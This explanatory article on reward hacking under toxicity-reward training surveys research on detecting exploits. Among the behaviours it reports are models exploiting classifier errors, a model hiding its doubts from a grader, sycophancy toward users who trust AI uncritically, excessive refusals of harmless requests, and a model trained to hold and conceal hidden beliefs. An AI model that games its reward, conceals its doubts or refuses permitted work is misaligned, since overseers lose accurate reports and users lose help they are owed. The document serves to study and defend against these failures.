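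If a model trained on a toxicity reward became a reward-seeker, correcting the classifier's known errors would help less than it does with an ordinary model. An ordinary model has to find each error by accident, and the trick stops earning reward once developers fix the error. A reward-seeker could exploit an error it had never encountered in training, for instance after reading that a certain classifier scores only the start of a long text.

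## How can developers check what a toxicity reward has taught?

Developers usually watch the average reward during training. It rises when a model stops writing abuse, but also when the model learns to refuse everything or to write text that the classifier misclassifies. Developers need other evidence to tell these cases apart.

Standard benchmarks may not show what a toxicity reward has taught. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with deliberately biased graders, such as ones that favoured self-praise. Where the model learned to exploit the bias, the biased reward kept rising while an unbiased version fell or levelled off. Yet some of the affected models lost very little on general benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same divergence between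 the training reward and an independent score.

The timing of exploitation is also unpredictable. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied models learning to write code and found that the point at which exploits took over varied substantially between repeated runs and wasn't determined by a model's initial rate of exploitation. A clean first run therefore doesn't guarantee that the second will be clean.

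### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. It asks what reward would explain the difference between the trained model and the original one. If training has reached the exact solution of the usual objective, a formula from the derivation of that solution gives the answer:

*R*(*y*) = β log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] + β log *Z*.

In the earlier example with three continuations, training with β = 0.2 changed their probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. The first term of the formula, computed from the unrounded probabilities, gives 0.12, −0.28 and −0.68. The true rewards were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so each inferred value is 0.78 too low. This difference is β log *Z*, which is the same for every reply to a given prompt. Developers can therefore use the model's behaviour to infer the differences in reward between replies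 to the same prompt, but not the absolute rewards. If they don't know β, they can't determine the scale of those differences either.

Limited examples create a more serious ambiguity. Suppose every toxic text in the sample attacks a minority by name, and no harmless text mentions one. A reward that penalises abuse and a reward that penalises any mention of a minority then fit the sample equally well. Developers can tell them apart only with further examples, such as harmless sentences that name a minority.

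### Rewards reconstructed from toxicity training

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to toxicity, using two small Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters.

In a first demonstration, the smaller model completed short sentences with an adjective. Before reinforcement learning, 151 of 500 completions used an adjective from a toxic list, and afterwards none did. The researchers then fitted a reward that scored the later harmless completions above the earlier toxic ones. This fitted reward had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90, or about 80% accuracy on a balanced set. This was an easy case, because the true reward only checked adjectives against two lists.

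The main experiment used 2,000 of Jigsaw's comments, half of them toxic, with 500 held out for testing. The headline accuracy was 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, but the detailed error analysis gives 75% and 85%. The smaller model's inferred reward missed half of the toxic test comments and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. The larger model's reward caught 95% of the toxic comments but wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless ones.

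These figures measure agreement with human labels, but a developer checking a reward needs the reconstruction to match the original reward, including its mistakes. The larger model's reconstructed reward agreed with the original on only 72% of the test comments. Together with the other published rates, this implies that the original reward misclassified about 83 of the 500 comments and that the reconstruction repeated only about 10 of those errors. Two unrelated classifiers with the same error rates would share at least that many by chance. The overlap is probably this low because Joselowitz and colleagues seem to have used labelled comments as stand-ins for the output of a perfectly trained model. Fitting a reward to such comments is close to training a new toxicity classifier.

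The experiment also shows that inferred rewards are ambiguous. Each of 60 rounds of fitting produced a version of the reward, and eight versions that performed similarly well assigned quite different rewards. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the versions might represent different human preferences. But all of them came from one run on one set of labels, so the variety more likely means that the data only loosely constrain the reward.

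When reinforcement learning had barely changed the smaller model, the inferred reward classified every toxic comment as harmless. This shows that the training failed, but developers could find that out with much less work by comparing toxicity scores before and after training.

### Separating the clean part from the exploits

The remaining methods have promising results on other rewards, but their developers didn't test them on a toxicity reward.

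In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) infer a reward and then try to repair it. For each prompt, they collect one reply from the trained model and four from the original, and train a network to pick out the trained model's reply. The probability that a reply *y* is the trained model's is proportional to π(*y*)/π₀(*y*), where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and original models assign to it. This ratio equals exp(*R*(*y*)/β)/*Z*. All five replies share the same *Z*, so it cancels, and the network can learn *R* (in units of β) without computing *Z*. In tests with five known reward models, the inferred reward had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true one.

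A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, then splits the inferred reward into a sum of contributions from features such as hedging or stock refusal phrases. Developers supply 100 to 500 known examples of an exploit. A feature counts as exploitative if it raises the reward on those examples and its contribution there is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. The other features make up the clean part of the reward.

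Beigi and colleagues tested this on padded answers, excessive refusals, and an artificial reward with known flaws. The exploitative part of the reward separated exploits from ordinary replies with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploit scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary reply.

They then retrained the model in several ways. The gap in the table is the measured reward minus the true reward in the artificial test, and the refusal rates come from the test of excessive refusals.

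| Training | Gap | Refusals of harmless requests | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Original reward, KL regularization | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Clean part only | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Clean part minus exploitative part | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |

With the last method, the true reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38, while the measured reward (the true reward plus the gap) fell from 5.38 to 4.79. A developer who watched only the measured reward would have thought the repair had made the model worse.

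The method needs known examples, so it only works on exploits that somebody has already noticed. It also misses bias against identity terms, because a feature can count as exploitative only if it raises the reward, and this bias lowers the reward for harmless text. A feature that penalises the word "gay" would therefore stay in the clean part, and retraining would preserve the bias.

### Optimising a prompt instead of the model

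Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, look for ways to exploit a reward by optimising a model's prompt instead of its parameters. One language model follows the prompt and receives rewards for its replies. Another reads a batch of ten replies with their rewards and rewrites the prompt to earn more. If the new prompt earns higher rewards on the same batch, it joins a pool of candidates for further rewriting. The resulting strategy usually appears in the prompt in plain English.

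They tried this on three tasks with flawed rewards. The first rewarded wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when a hint pointed to them. The second rewarded agreement with delusional ideas, but only for users who trusted AI uncritically. In the third, the model had to link two words through common phrases and criticise its own answer. A grader read the criticism along with the answer, so the model could score better by hiding its doubts. One optimised prompt told the model to call every link valid and never express doubt.

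Removing such instructions lowered the measured reward and raised the true one. In the word task, when the language model that edited the prompts had a description of the exploit, the true reward rose from 0.39 to 0.49 and the share of replies using the exploit fell from 47% to 25%. With only a general definition of reward hacking, the model left most of the harmful instructions in place, and the share fell only to 43%. In the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the description of the exploit.

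An optimised prompt that describes an exploit is good evidence that the reward favours it, but the absence of an exploit from the prompt is much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning won't find one. In two of the three tasks, no prompt fully matched the reward that reinforcement learning achieved. Without an instruction to look for exploits, only one of nine optimisation runs in each of those tasks produced prompts with an exploit rate above 60%. Showing the optimiser replies from a model trained with reinforcement learning raised the final reward in the word task by 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1. This method helps to explain what a trained model has learned, but it can't warn developers before training because it needs that model's replies.

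The main attraction is that it takes fewer runs of the model, since reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many. With a toxicity reward, an optimiser given ten scored replies at a time might well detect that apologies score highly. It would be less likely to detect a small penalty for mentioning a group's name, and it would probably never generate the meaningless strings that reinforcement learning can reach through many small changes.

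### Comparing token probabilities

After training, developers can compare the model's predictions with the original model's. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run both models on ordinary web text and subtract the original's logits (the raw scores that determine each token's probability) from the trained model's. They recommend using the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts. At each position, they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then find which tokens appear most often across the lists.

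The hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The resulting list pointed to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, "chocolate" ranked high, which matched the belief that reward models prefer recipes containing it. Which beliefs showed up depended on the choice of text. A belief about Spanish replies showed up only with Spanish or multilingual text.

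Kocher and colleagues list tokens that became more likely, but a toxicity reward works largely by making tokens less likely, so developers could sort the same differences in the opposite direction. Slurs should then appear near the top, and harmless identity terms beside them would be a warning sign. In the earlier example, "My gay neighbour fixed the fence" earned 0.5 less than the same sentence without "gay". At β = 0.2, the best policy would lower the logit of "gay" relative to "neighbour" after "My" by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, a large shift. However, a word's logit may also fall because abuse often follows it in web text, so developers would need to test the word in harmless sentences before blaming the classifier.

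### Rubrics with fixed signs

Another approach uses a reward that developers can read from the start. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into 329 rubric items, each describing one behaviour, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores a reply on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers fitted the weights to a language model's rankings of replies.

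This exposed a fault that a single score would have hidden. With rankings from the model Gemma, the fitted weight on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was positive, although the principles discourage it. Developers can correct such a weight by hand, or set the signs in advance so that undesirable behaviours can never have a positive weight. A toxicity rubric could require a negative weight on insults, for example.

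A fixed sign stops an insult from directly raising the reward, but a reply containing one can still get a high total reward if it scores well on other items. The sign also doesn't help if the grader misses a veiled insult or the rubric omits a harm. It doesn't prevent a bug elsewhere in the code from reversing the whole reward, as happened at OpenAI.

The experiments covered political slant, harmfulness, sycophancy and gender bias. When Gaebler and colleagues added gender bias to the preference labels, ordinary reward models passed it on to the trained model, while rubric rewards mostly did not. Rubrics without fixed signs resisted the bias about as well, so the resistance came from the rubric format rather than the signs. The training also put less pressure on models to find exploits than reinforcement learning does, because the models learned from the highest-scoring replies in a fixed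 collection instead of repeatedly generating new ones.

### A practical checking procedure

Developers can run five simpler checks with ordinary tools. Each one can miss faults that another would catch:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward's sign on known examples | Reversed signs and swapped labels | Classifier errors on less obvious text |
| Matched sentences that differ only in group name | Bias against identity terms | Bias against dialects and unlisted groups |
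| Second classifier, kept out of training | Exploits of the first classifier's own errors | Errors that both classifiers share |
| Reading the highest-reward samples | Gibberish, empty replies, needless refusals and apologies | Rare failures, and harmless topics the model now avoids |
| Diversity and perplexity | Mode collapse and lost fluency | Fluent, varied text that is still toxic or unhelpful |

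Developers should first check that the reward has the right sign, because this takes only minutes. They should use the actual training code to compute the final reward for a few dozen texts whose toxicity is obvious, since that code may flip the sign even if the classifier is right. They should then run a few updates and confirm that the harmless texts become more likely relative to the toxic ones. The KL penalty needs a separate test. It starts at zero for every text, so developers can train the model briefly on one text, then confirm that the penalty lowers that text's reward.

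Before training, developers can test the classifier with matched sentences. It should give nearly the same score to "My Muslim neighbour fixed the fence" and "My Christian neighbour fixed the fence". Even a gap of 0.1 matters, since at β = 0.2 it changes the relative odds of two texts by a factor of about 1.65. After training, developers can compare each sentence's probability under the old and new models to see whether one has fallen more than the other. They can also test matched insults, because a classifier may penalise an insult less when it targets one group than another. To test dialect, people who speak it need to rewrite whole sentences, since swapping a single word isn't enough.

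Developers should score the same samples with both the training classifier and a second classifier at regular intervals in every run. If the training reward keeps rising while the second classifier's scores get worse, they should pause and have people rate a few hundred samples. A guard model with public weights is a better second classifier than another model trained on Jigsaw's comments. If developers repeatedly pick the model version that scores best on the second classifier, they will start selecting for its errors as well.

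**Reading samples.** A small random sample can easily miss rare exploits. If 1% of outputs contain one, a random sample of 50 has only a 39% chance of including any. Exploits should be more common among the highest-reward samples, but with a reward of 1 minus the toxicity score, thousands of ordinary texts may be almost tied for the highest reward. Developers should therefore also read the texts on which the two classifiers disagree most. To see what the model has stopped writing, they need to compare its replies with the original model's replies to the same prompts, including harmless prompts about minorities.

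Developers should track diversity and perplexity together, because a model that gives everyone the same polite sentence can have very low perplexity. They should measure perplexity with a separate, fixed model and use samples from the original model as the baseline. To measure diversity, they should compare embeddings and count shared openings as well as measure word overlap, because word overlap missed the narrowing in Tava's red-teaming experiment.
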